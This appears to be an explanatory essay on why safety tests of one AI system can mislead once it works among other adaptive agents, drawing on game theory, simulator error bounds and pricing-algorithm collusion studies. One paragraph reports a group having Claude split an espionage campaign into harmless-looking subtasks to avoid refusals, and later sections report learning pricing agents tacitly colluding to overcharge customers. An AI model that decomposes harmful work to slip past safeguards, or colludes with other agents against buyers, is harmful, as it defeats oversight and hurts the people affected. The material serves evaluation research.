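# Validity of single-system safety testing when deployment environments contain other adaptive AI

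## What does a safety test of a single AI system measure?

Single-system safety testing means examining one AI system at a time, usually before release, to estimate how often it will do something harmful in use. The tester gives the system a set of tasks, records its behaviour and treats the record as evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Nothing else in the test environment learns. In deployment, however, many AI systems now work alongside other people's AI systems, which adapt to what they encounter. Whether a test result still holds under those conditions is a question of validity, meaning the degree to which the result supports a given claim about deployment.

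### From a list of tasks to a failure rate

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps of an ordinary pre-deployment test. The paper is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which nine countries and the European Union work on methods for measuring AI. Evaluators first decide why they are testing and define what they want to measure. They then choose tasks and fix a protocol, which covers the wording of the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring rules. Next they run the model, usually several times per task, score the outputs and report the result with a margin of error. The paper covers tests of capability, not safeguards, but a safety test can follow much the same order, scoring harmful outputs instead of wrong answers.

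Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and the model complies with 12. The measured failure rate is 1.2%, and sampling error gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report the AI company published with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives a full-scale example. The testers tried single harmful requests, longer conversations and attacks on the models while they acted as agents, mostly using the final snapshot from training.

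The last step, inferring a rate in use from the count in the test, requires two inferences that are easy to mistake for one. The first is from the test questions to similar questions. *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider margin of error because the test questions might happen to be easy or hard. The second inference, from similar questions to deployment, assumes that conditions of use resemble conditions of testing, a property that evaluators call external validity. The International Network advises testers to make the prompts, the style of interaction and the difficulty of the tasks approximate real use.

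Such advice covers what the system receives, but not how its surroundings react to what it does. The arithmetic above treats the 1,000 requests as draws from a fixed pool, so request 501 is the same whatever the model did with request 500. Among other agents, what a system meets next week may depend on how it behaved this week, because the others have seen that behaviour and adjusted. Testers rarely write down the premise that nothing will respond, probably because it is trivially true in an exam-style test. A run of 100,000 requests would shrink the interval to about a tenth of its width, but the result would still depend on that premise.

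### Four kinds of test environment

How much a test leaves out depends on what else is in the system's environment. The simplest environment contains no other agents, as when a model answers a list of chemistry questions or repairs a program in a private copy of the code.

A tester can add agents whose lines or moves are scripted in advance. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a model makes a series of decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. The model can come to distrust the lying scout, but the scout keeps lying at the same rate however the model treats its reports.

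In a third kind of environment, the other agents react according to a fixed rule. For example, a shop's software that always matches the lowest price in town may change the shop's price every day, but the rule it follows stays the same. A highly capable AI model also fits this category if the tester locks its weights (the numbers set by training) and wipes its memory between runs.

The fourth kind contains agents that learn. For example, two shops might each run software that recalculates every week which prices have earned the most, so each changes how it reacts to the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adaptive from non-adaptive agents by whether their strategies vary over time. Actions and the state of the world vary in both cases, but only adaptive agents have a learning procedure that changes their strategies.

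The first three are fixed environments because their rules for responding do not change. A co-player is any other agent, rival or partner, that acts in the same environment as the system under test, and an adaptive agent is one that changes its behaviour in response to others. An observer can easily mistake a frozen co-player for an adaptive one. The price-matching shop looks active but never learns, while a learning program may stay the same for a month until its next update. A simulation full of reacting agents can therefore still be a fixed environment.

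### How agents change after release

Deployed agents adapt when developers retrain them, often on data from recent use, which changes their weights. They can also learn within a session without any change to their weights, because the text they have already read and written affects what they do next. This is called in-context learning. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment with a simple negotiation game in which repeated play and self-critique made language-model agents more aggressive bargainers.

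The third way requires no learning by the agent, because its operator rewrites the prompt or swaps in another version. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 on the company's own chat site, safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that an operator places before every conversation) improved the model's handling of harmful requests without any change to its weights, according to the Anthropic system card. A different operator's instructions can presumably raise the failure rate. Replacing agents can also change the behavior that others face, since developers and users drop agents that do badly and keep those that do well. To a competitor, a company that installs a better bargaining agent every quarter looks much like a single agent that learns.

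These changes happen at different speeds. Retraining may take weeks, an operator can edit a prompt in a minute, and in-context learning can alter behavior from one message to the next. The system under test can also change in all three ways, so a test result applies to a particular version with a particular prompt and memory.

### Two sellers

A hypothetical market illustrates what goes wrong and introduces the few game theory terms the subject needs. Sellers A and B offer the same product, which costs each 6 to supply. Each week, each seller sets a price of either 10 or 9. A hundred buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. The table gives the weekly profits, with A's first.

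| | B charges 10 | B charges 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 10 | 200, 200 | 0, 300 |
| A charges 9 | 300, 0 | 150, 150 |

The numbers in the cells are payoffs, which are what each agent gets given what both did. An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B charges 10, A's best response is to charge 9, which earns it 300 instead of 200. If B charges 9, A's best response is still 9, which earns it 150 instead of nothing. The same holds for B, so in a single week the pair of prices (9, 9) is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others. Both sellers would earn more at (10, 10), but each could then gain by undercutting the other.

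Over many weeks a seller needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. Suppose A's software charges 10 in the first week and then copies B's price from the previous week. A tester wants to know how often the software overcharges, meaning sets the price at 10, and runs it for 100 weeks against a scripted rival that always charges 9. The software charges 10 in the first week and 9 in the other 99, so the tester finds that it overcharges in 1% of weeks and passes it.

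In the real market B learns, and B's owner cares about long-run profit. If B charges 9 every week, it earns 300 once and 150 every week after that, because A lowers its price too. If B alternates between the two prices, it averages 150. If B stays at 10, A does too, and B earns 200 every week. Keeping the price high is therefore the best long-run response to A's policy, and a learning procedure that finds this response will keep both sellers at 10 permanently. A's software then overcharges in 100% of weeks, even though its code hasn't changed.

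One per cent is the correct rate for this software against a seller that always charges 9, but it has almost no validity as a claim about a market that includes B. A test can also make the system look more harmful than it is. Against a scripted rival that always charges 10, the software would have charged 10 in all 100 weeks and failed badly, although it would do hardly any harm beside a rival that undercuts it and keeps its price low. Because the error can run in either direction, a tester cannot correct the result by adding a safety margin. The example shows only that such errors can happen. Experiments would have to show whether real pricing programs learn to charge the high price.

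### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

The two sellers illustrate a more general claim by Hammond and colleagues. They write that AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation", and that models evaluators have judged safe individually can still cause harm in combination. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the point to agents that a single organisation owns and configures, writing that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". This does not establish how often groups of agents go wrong, and Hammond and colleagues count greater robustness among the possible benefits of systems with many agents.

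In their driving experiment, they fine-tuned one language model on US rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. Each model learned a workable convention, but when the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning itself may account for part of the gap, because the baseline was a pair of untuned models rather than a pair tuned on the same country's rules. Neither model learned anything during the encounter, so agents that seem sound individually can fail together even when none of them adapts. Adaptation is an additional source of risk.

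A criminal case from 2025 has the same structure. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Anthropic's Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. A test that checked whether the model refused each subtask would have given it little reason to refuse.

The question has become practical because AI agents now interact in ordinary business. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues still called groups of advanced agents relatively rare, but they cited AI systems that already trade million-dollar assets and work on software that bids automatically in auctions. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that agents were taking on more tasks in shared codebases and markets. It had also seen agents with conflicting goals interfere with each other in real deployments,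 and it built an experiment based on that pattern. Agents can also interact within a single firm. Reid and colleagues give the example of a personnel agent that processes a new employee and has to coordinate with one agent that grants computer access and another that sets up pay. Different departments may have automated these jobs separately and, presumably, tested them separately too.

### Why testers still take one system at a time

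Cost is the most obvious reason for testing one system at a time. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations with limited time, expertise or resources. Experiments with many copies of a model are very expensive, as Hammond and colleagues concede, and it is hard to build a test world realistic enough for the findings to transfer. There are also many combinations to test. Twenty different agents make 190 pairs, not counting larger groups, and each update to an agent creates new combinations. Some of the agents will belong to competitors, who may not want to share them.

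Single-system tests are also repeatable. Evaluators can run last year's model and this year's on the same tasks, with the same scoring, and compare the results. A model's outputs can vary between runs even at the settings meant to remove randomness, but more runs will average out this noise. If the test includes co-players that learn, they will have changed by the second run unless the evaluators can reset them all.

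Testing a system alone also makes it easier to locate a fault. If a model on its own gives instructions for a weapon, its developer knows which system to repair, and the failure counts regardless of what other agents exist. In the two-seller market, it is much less clear where to make the repair, because A only copies and B only responds sensibly to A. Researchers who train several agents together face a related difficulty, the credit assignment problem, in which they cannot easily tell whose action produced a good or bad outcome. A tester who holds everything else fixed avoids this problem, because any change in the score beyond chance must come from the system. This helps a developer fix a model, but it depends on fixed conditions that the model will no longer have once it works beside agents that adapt.

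## When does a result against fixed conditions carry over to deployment?

A test result carries over when the system would do about as much harm among the co-players it meets in deployment as it did among those in the test. Formally, V(π; σ) is the expected harm when the system under test follows policy π and its co-players follow σ. Harm can be anything the tester can measure, such as the share of weeks in which a seller overcharges or the chance that an agent leaks a password. A single-system test estimates V for one π and one σ. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) similarly treats each fixed co-player policy as a separate environment. If the co-player's policy changes, the same action by the agent can have a different result.

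### Four parts of the gap

The gap between the measured rate and the harm in use has four parts.

| Part of the gap | Where it comes from | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The tester ran a limited number of trials | V(π; test co-players) − measured rate |
| Population gap | The co-players on release day differ from those in the test | V(π; release-day co-players) − V(π; test co-players) |
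| Reaction gap | Co-players respond to π | V(π; adapted co-players) − V(π; release-day co-players) |
| Version gap | π itself changes to π′, and co-players adjust again | V(π′; later co-players) − V(π; adapted co-players) |

The four differences add up exactly to the total because each starts from the quantity where the one above it ends. Adding runs shrinks the sampling error but doesn't change the other three.

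The copying seller from the two-seller market opens at 10 and its software has no randomness, so its 1% overcharging rate against a rival fixed at 9 has no sampling error. Suppose the seller operates in many separate markets, and in a tenth of them the rival already charges 10 every week. The rate over the first 100 weeks is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%, a population gap of 9.9 points. Suppose rivals then learn that a high price is profitable, until half of them charge 10. Over a fresh 100 weeks the rate is 50.5%, which adds a reaction gap of 39.6 points. If the owner then installs a version that always charges 9, the rate falls to zero and the version gap is −50.5 points. The rate in use is now only one point below the test result, but only because the three gaps nearly cancel out.

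The population gap can be very large even if nobody learns anything. If two shops buy the same copying program, both copies open at 10 and then keep copying each other's 10, so each charges the high price in all 100 weeks, compared with one week against the rival fixed at 9. A single slip is enough to end this steady high price. If one copy charges 9 in week 2, the two swap prices every week from then on, and the other copy charges 10 in only 51 of the 100 weeks.

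A single slip matters so much because it changes the situation for every later choice. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits a simulator's error into two parts. The first comes from getting the reaction wrong in a given situation, and the second from the simulated population having drifted into different situations from the real one. A tester who checks co-players one reaction at a time would see only the first.

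### How small differences add up

Suppose a tester has good reason to think that the co-players in deployment behave almost like those in the test. A standard measure of the difference is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the test rival charges 10 in 5% of weeks and the real one does so in 6%, the total variation is 0.01.

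Take an episode of T steps, and suppose that after any given history the two sets of co-players differ by at most ε. Two distributions that differ by ε share at least 1 − ε of their probability. One can therefore imagine running the test and the deployment side by side with shared dice, so that at each step the co-players make the same choice in both with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as they have always done so, the system under test has seen the same things in both and acts in the same way. The chance that the two runs are still identical after T steps is at least (1 − ε)^T. Only runs that have separated can differ in harm, so

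|P(harm in deployment) − P(harm in test)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the probability of harm can differ by up to 63 percentage points, since 1 − 0.99^100 is about 0.63. The table gives the bound for other values.

| Difference per step (ε) | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
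| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To keep the gap between test and deployment results below 5 percentage points over 100 steps, a tester needs co-players that match the deployed ones to within about 0.05% per step. This is harder with more co-players because their differences add up. Ten that act independently and differ by 0.1% each can differ jointly by about 1%.

The argument about overlap comes from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), which uses it to compare an agent's performance in a true environment and in an imperfect model of it. Earlier proofs added up the error at every step, which with these numbers gives 100 × 1% = 100% and so rules nothing out. Lobel and Parr also showed that no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. In their example, an agent stays in a good state forever in one environment, but in the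 other it has a small chance at each step of falling permanently into a bad state. If harm is measured as a share of steps instead of a single event, their formula gives a maximum gap of about 37 percentage points for the same ε and T.

The copying seller also comes close to the worst case. If harm means that the seller charges 10 at any time after the first week, it never occurs against a rival that always charges 9. It occurs in 63% of 101-week runs against a rival that charges 10 by mistake in 1% of weeks, because a single mistake is enough. However, the average share of weeks in which the seller charges 10 rises only from about 1% to about 2%. How far a result carries over therefore depends heavily on whether the tester cares about an average or about something that must never happen.

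*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness of such bounds that improvement has to come from training better simulators, not from sharper analysis. Length is a particular problem for tests of agents. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents across organisations, failures that arise from interaction often need time to emerge, spread and grow, and question-and-answer tests generally miss them. A longer test can catch more of these failures, but every extra step gives the simulated co-players another chance to behave differently from the real ones.

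ε is also hard to know. The bound requires the co-players to behave similarly after every history, including histories that never came up in the test. A rival that always charges 9 and a rival that copies the tested seller's price look identical as long as that seller charges 9. After the seller has charged 10 for a week, one rival charges 9 and the other charges 10, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless.

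The same arithmetic applies when the system under test changes. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a stability score for long-running personal AI agents. The score is 1 minus the total variation between the agent's choices on a fixed set of probe situations before and after a memory reset or a swap of the underlying model. A score of 0.99 still allows the same 63-point difference over 100 steps. The probes may also miss the situations in which the new version behaves differently.

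### What past behaviour can show about a new policy

To reduce the reaction gap, a tester might study how co-players have behaved in the past and build this into the test. Economists tried the equivalent when they estimated equations for how households and firms behave, then used them to simulate a new tax or a different inflation rate. The Lucas critique, from *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), is that these equations describe choices people made in response to the old policy. Under a new policy, different choices are best, so the equations change.

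One of the paper's examples is an investment tax credit, which lets firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their taxes. Existing estimates of its effect assumed that firms expect every tax change to be permanent. But firms that know a credit is temporary have a reason to buy while it lasts. Lucas calculated that a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one would change the amount of capital firms want to hold by about 4.5 times as much as the permanence assumption implies. The ratio was about 7 in the extreme case of a credit that comes often and never lasts. Lucas expected a more realistic treatment of delays to lower the 4.5 somewhat, but still thought the estimates could be several times too low.

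Lucas did not dispute that econometric models forecast well over the short term, but he argued that this success is no evidence about what happens when the policy changes. A tester who runs new pricing software against rivals' prices from last year has the same problem, because the rivals chose those prices while facing the old software. The replay might match the market almost perfectly for as long as the old software stays in place, but that match is no evidence of how rivals will respond to the new software.

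Simulated agents don't remove the difficulty if their rules are fixed. *ADAGE* (2025), a framework for simulating many agents at once, mitigates the problem by having agents learn rules that adapt as their environment changes. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) found a related failure in AI models that learn to predict an economy, where those that had learned only statistical patterns did badly when the policy regime changed. A model that represents preferences and technology separately from the policy rule can combine them with a new rule, but if people act on expectations about the future, someone still has to work out their new behaviour. This suggests that knowing the co-players' goals, as well as their past behaviour, helps in a safety test.

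How much the critique matters in practice is an empirical question. Keynesian economists later doubted that such shifts explained the combination of high inflation and high unemployment in the 1970s. Lucas also allowed that responses are predictable when a policy follows a stable rule that the people affected understand. Likewise, an AI system that behaves consistently and openly may be easier to test than one whose operator changes it without notice, because co-players' reactions to it have time to settle into a pattern.

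### Retraining in a world that responds

Lucas's argument does not show where repeated adjustment leads. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this for models whose predictions affect what they predict. For instance, a bank that forecasts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data the world produces once a model with parameters θ is in use. A test on existing data measures a new model on data that the old model helped to produce, but the new model's performance after release depends on the data it helps to produce itself.

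A simplified version of one of their examples, with invented numbers, shows the difference. Suppose one group of borrowers would default 20 percentage points more often than average if the bank made no forecast, and each point in the bank's forecast raises the true figure by a quarter of a point. The bank fits its model to the old data and forecasts 20. Once the model is in use, the true figure rises to 25, so a forecast that was exactly right in the test is now 5 points too low. Retraining raises the forecast to 25, which raises the true figure to 26.25, and with further retraining both settle at about 26.7.

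Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single point if s < γ/β, where s is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far they shift for a given change in the model. The loss function scores the model's errors; γ is the least it curves as the model's parameters change, and β limits how fast its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the settling point by at most sβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this factor is below 1. In the bank example the factor is a quarter. If s is too large, retraining can continue forever without settling. This can also happen when the data react suddenly to a change in the model. In one of their counterexamples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so the retrained forecast jumps between 0 and 1 indefinitely.

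These results assume that the same model produces the same data no matter when it is deployed. Co-players that learn violate this assumption because their reactions depend on their past experience. Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop the assumption in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They prove that retraining methods reach a form of stability however the world responds, provided their average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The result extends to several learners at once and to reactions that depend on the whole history. But it applies to all the models deployed along the way, taken together, and not to the last one alone. A single stable model may not exist, and where one does, finding it can be computationally intractable.

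Even a system that has settled may be doing harm. A stable model is the best choice for the data it produces, but those data may be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which methods for finding stable points converge to the model with the highest loss. Two copying sellers that stay at 10 have also settled, at their customers' expense. An operator can tell that adaptation has slowed when the numbers stop moving, but still has to measure the harm.

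### Co-players that remember

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, asked what an agent can learn by trial and error when its opponent reacts to its past moves. Their answer depends on how one measures regret, which is how much better the agent could have done with some alternative. (Regret can also serve as a standard for auditing agents, a separate use.)

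Suppose seller B has charged 9 for 100 weeks against the copying seller A. B earned 300 in the first week and 150 in each of the other 99, or 15,150 in total. Had B charged 10 throughout, A would have copied that price, and B would have earned 200 every week, or 20,000. The difference, 4,850, is B's policy regret, which accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to the alternative. The usual way to calculate regret keeps A's prices as they were, 10 once and 9 after that. Against those prices, charging 10 would have earned B 200 in the first week and nothing afterwards, so B seems to have nothing to regret. A replay of recorded prices has the same flaw, because it compares policies using A's reactions to only one of them.

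If the opponent has unlimited memory, no learning method can guarantee that its average policy regret per round falls towards zero. The opponent can pick a first move that the learner makes with some probability p above zero, then impose a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner makes that move and 0 if it doesn't. The learner's expected loss then grows in proportion to p times the number of rounds, whatever it does after the first round, while starting with another move and sticking to it would have led to no loss. Testing two versions of a system one after the other in the same live market raises a similar problem. The co-players' response to the second version may depend on their experience with the first, and the tester can't restart the market.

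The learner can do much better if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. It can then hold each action for a block of rounds longer than m, so by the end of the block the opponent is reacting only to that action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed that this technique turns any method with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret, although it learns more slowly. For the standard problem of choosing repeatedly among a few options, total policy regret grows no faster than the number of rounds to the power two-thirds, so the average per round falls towards zero.

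The copying seller has a memory of one week. If B alternates between 9 and 10 every week, it earns 300 whenever it charges 9 and nothing whenever it charges 10, so 9 looks far better. If B holds each price for ten weeks, it averages 165 at 9 and 180 at 10, which correctly ranks 10 higher. Dropping the first week of each block gives the true long-run figures of 150 and 200. A tester who wants to know how co-players react to a system can use the same approach, as long as the co-players' memory is short compared with the length of the test.

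When the situation in a game changes from step to step, learning can take an impractical number of attempts even if the opponent has a short memory. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) found in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* that this can happen if the opponent's way of responding changes over time. Even if it doesn't change, the learner may have to try a large share of its possible policies, because the response to one need not reveal anything about the response to another. With two actions, ten situations and five steps, there are 2^50 policies, about a million billion. Their algorithms work when the opponent is also consistent, meaning it responds similarly to similar policies.

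These impossibility results allow for opponents whose only aim is to make the learner look bad, and most businesses have other goals. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that the two kinds of regret can conflict, so that keeping one low forces the other to be high. But both stay low when two players each pursue their own payoff with learning methods that have low ordinary regret and don't react too sharply to recent events. So a tester probably doesn't have to plan for the worst conceivable co-player in an ordinary market. The impossibility results are more relevant in security work, where some opponents do try to defeat the system.

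### When a fixed test transfers

A result carries over most clearly when the harm doesn't depend on what anyone else does, as with giving out instructions for a weapon, because V(π; σ) is then the same for every σ. This applies only to claims about the response to a given request, since people choose how often to send such requests and how to reword them after a refusal. A test can therefore show that a model complies with a particular request without showing how often it will do so in deployment.

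A test result can also carry over when there is no repeated contact, because co-players cannot respond to behaviour they have not seen or heard about. This removes the reaction gap, and for a single-step encounter the bound is just ε. The tester still needs a realistic starting population, and the contact has to be new for both sides. A purchasing agent may deal with each supplier only once, but if the suppliers all use software from one provider that learns from every negotiation, that software encounters the agent repeatedly and can adapt to it.

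Negligible influence on others has a similar effect. A small investor whose orders barely move the price can test a trading program on recorded prices with little error from this source. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, s is then close to zero. They show that ordinary training gives the best model if the data don't depend on the model at all, and that a weak dependence keeps the stable model close to the best one under suitable conditions on the loss. The relevant influence is that of all copies of the policy combined. Pricing software may hardly affect a city's market when one shop uses it, but may well set the price there when 10,000 shops do.

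A test result can hold for a while even when the other AI systems react to the one being tested. If their developers update them once a month, a test against the current versions may stay valid until the next update, provided those versions don't also learn within a session. Testers could give such a result an expiry date, but they would need to know how often the developers release updates.

Whether a result also covers a slightly different version of the system depends on the consistency that Nguyen-Tang and Arora had to assume. A rival might ignore any price at or above its own but start a price war as soon as someone undercuts it by a cent. Against that rival, an update that lowers the system's prices by one cent could invalidate the old test result.

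## Can pricing algorithms that compete when tested alone keep prices high together?

The copying seller in the two-seller market had its rule from the start, but much real pricing software learns its rules from sales data. Economists have tested whether two such programs can reach high prices without anyone planning it. They call this tacit collusion, which means that rivals keep prices or profits above the competitive level without an agreement. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so the software's owners might not be breaking the law.

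### Two sellers that start from nothing

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) set up the standard experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their simulated market has two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. Buyers choose between the two products or buy nothing, and the share who buy from seller 1 is

share₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

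where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. Under this formula, known as logit demand, the cheaper seller gets more of the buyers but not all of them.

If the sellers met only once, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.47. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.93, the monopoly price. (Both figures are from Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, which reuses the same market.) Any price above 1.47 is supra-competitive, meaning higher than competing sellers would set in a one-shot Nash equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues measure success at collusion by the profit gain,

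Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per seller, π_N the profit at the Nash price and π_M the profit at the monopoly price. Competitive pricing gives 0 and monopoly pricing gives 1, or 100%.

| Price charged by both sellers | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (Nash) | 0.223 | 0% |
| 1.78 | 0.323 | 87% |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 100% |

The index rises faster than the price. In the middle row, the price of 1.78 is only about two-thirds of the way to the monopoly level, but the sellers already have most of the extra profit.

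Each seller runs Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. It can choose among 15 prices, from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price, and it remembers only the two prices of the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For every price in every situation the seller keeps one number, 3,375 in all. The number Q(s, a) estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging price a in situation s and choosing well from then on, with profit one period later counting for 95% as much. After each period the seller updates the single number it has just used:

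new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + 0.95 × highest Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how much weight new experience gets. A seller that always picked the price with the highest estimated value might never find a better one, so it also tries prices at random. At first it picks every price this way, then does so less often over time.

Neither program has the demand formula or instructions to cooperate. Each receives the other's past prices, but they have no other contact. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, usually ending a session once neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%, and in the main experiment it was 85%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56%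 with four.

### What happens when one seller cuts its price

High prices alone don't show that the sellers have learned to collude. When both charge 1.78, either could cut to about 1.60 and earn roughly 10% more in that period. A seller that holds its price may have learned that a cut will cost it money later, or it may not have learned that a cut raises its profit in the short term.

Calvano and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations by letting the sellers settle, forcing one to cut its price for a single period, and then letting both follow their learned rules again. If the two had been charging 1.78, the other seller typically responded by dropping to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. The seller that had made the cut then priced just above that. Both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. Counting later periods, the cut was unprofitable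 in more than 95% of cases, and on average it reduced the discounted profit of the seller that made it by 3–4%.

Economists describe the drop as punishment. In a sceptical review, *Algorithmic collusion*, Dorner (2021) points out that a retaliatory cut is hard to tell apart from ordinary competition if it costs the retaliating seller nothing. That is a fair worry here, because with the demand formula above, the best one-period reply to a rival at 1.60 is about 1.53, so a seller that drops to 1.54 gives up almost no profit. As another marker of collusion, Dorner suggests restraint when a price cut would obviously pay in the short term. The return to 1.78 fits that description much better than the drop does, since each seller goes back to a price that the other could profitably undercut for a period.

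Epivent and Lambin found that Q-learning sellers retaliate against price rises as well as cuts, which Banerjee notes would be a strange policy for a real business. Banerjee's sellers, which use neural networks and a simplified summary of recent prices, cut after a rival's cut and generally follow a rise. Their average price was 1.65, about 38% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

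Collusion of this kind requires sellers to remember past prices and give some weight to future profits. When Calvano and colleagues removed the sellers' memory, the profit gain was small. When they made a profit one period later count for only 35% as much, the gain fell to 16%. Up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the price grid, which doesn't contain the exact Nash price. So the programs do compete when competing is the only sensible choice.

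### The same program on its own

Suppose a tester runs one Q-learning seller against a rival that always charges the Nash price of 1.47. The seller's best reply is also 1.47, and Q-learning converges to the best policy in a fixed environment if it explores enough, so the seller would settle on the competitive price and pass the test. Against a rival fixed at 1.78, it would learn to undercut to about 1.60, which would also look competitive. When the rival is a second copy that is also learning, the same program with the same settings reaches a profit gain of 85%.

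The tester could instead take a seller that has already learned to collude, switch off its learning and test it against scripted prices, but would probably still find little. Calvano and colleagues report that the learned rules, averaged across sessions, respond to most pairs of past prices with fairly competitive prices. A seller charges the high price mainly after the pair of prices that it and its partner have settled on, and that pair differs from session to session. A script that omits the pair could miss the collusion.

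A fixed environment can reveal the risk if the tester scripts the right reaction from rivals. For example, a Q-learning seller should learn to keep its price high against the copying seller from the two-seller market. But the tester has to guess in advance how rivals will react, and two learning programs develop their reactions to each other only once they start interacting.

### High prices by mistake

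Some high prices in these simulations do not result from strategy. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak simulated Q-learning sellers that chose how much to produce, and the sellers restricted output, which raises prices. They restricted it even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, although such sellers cannot punish a rival. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the programs' failure to learn the best policy. *Collusion by Mistake*, a 2024 paper by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, is named after this problem.

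Calvano and colleagues checked their own sellers by calculating the best reply to each seller's final rule. In about half of the sessions, both sellers were playing a best reply along the path of prices they followed. The average loss from not doing so was 0.2% of profit. Poor learning therefore can't explain much of the 85%, at least in that market.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four power generators that learn how to bid. Only some of the high-profit outcomes clearly showed signs of collusion. They recommend combining several checks, including a forced deviation and a second training run with short-sighted agents that have little memory.

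A high price harms customers equally whatever its cause, but the cause affects how long the harm is likely to last. If a seller overcharges by mistake, its owner can earn more by fixing the software, and a better-informed rival can take its customers. If each seller is playing a best reply to the other, neither owner has a reason to change anything.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Field evidence comes from the German petrol market, where pricing software based on machine learning became widely available in 2017. Stations there have to disclose their prices, which gives researchers detailed data and lets the software monitor every rival. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these data to compare stations before and after they adopted the software.

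Stations don't announce when they adopt pricing algorithms, so the researchers had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviors changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

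Stations that adopt pricing algorithms may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their profits, so the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often helps pay for new technology. The estimate could still be inaccurate if a brand changed other parts of its pricing at the same time.

Adoption raised margins, the gap between the retail price and the cost of the fuel, by about 15% overall. The increase came only from stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov estimate that when they did, margins were almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had adopted. The Marketing Science Institute's announcement of a 2024 talk by Ershov gives 30% (MSI, 2024). Either figure is large for a business that sells nearly identical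 products.

A two-station market where only one station has adopted pricing software is about as close as a real market comes to a single-system test. The match is imperfect because the other station's manager can still respond to the software's prices. Someone who evaluated the software there would have correctly found no rise in margins, but that finding would have stopped being true when the second station adopted pricing software too, even if the first station's software had stayed exactly the same. A trial at a station with no competitors would also have found no rise in margins.

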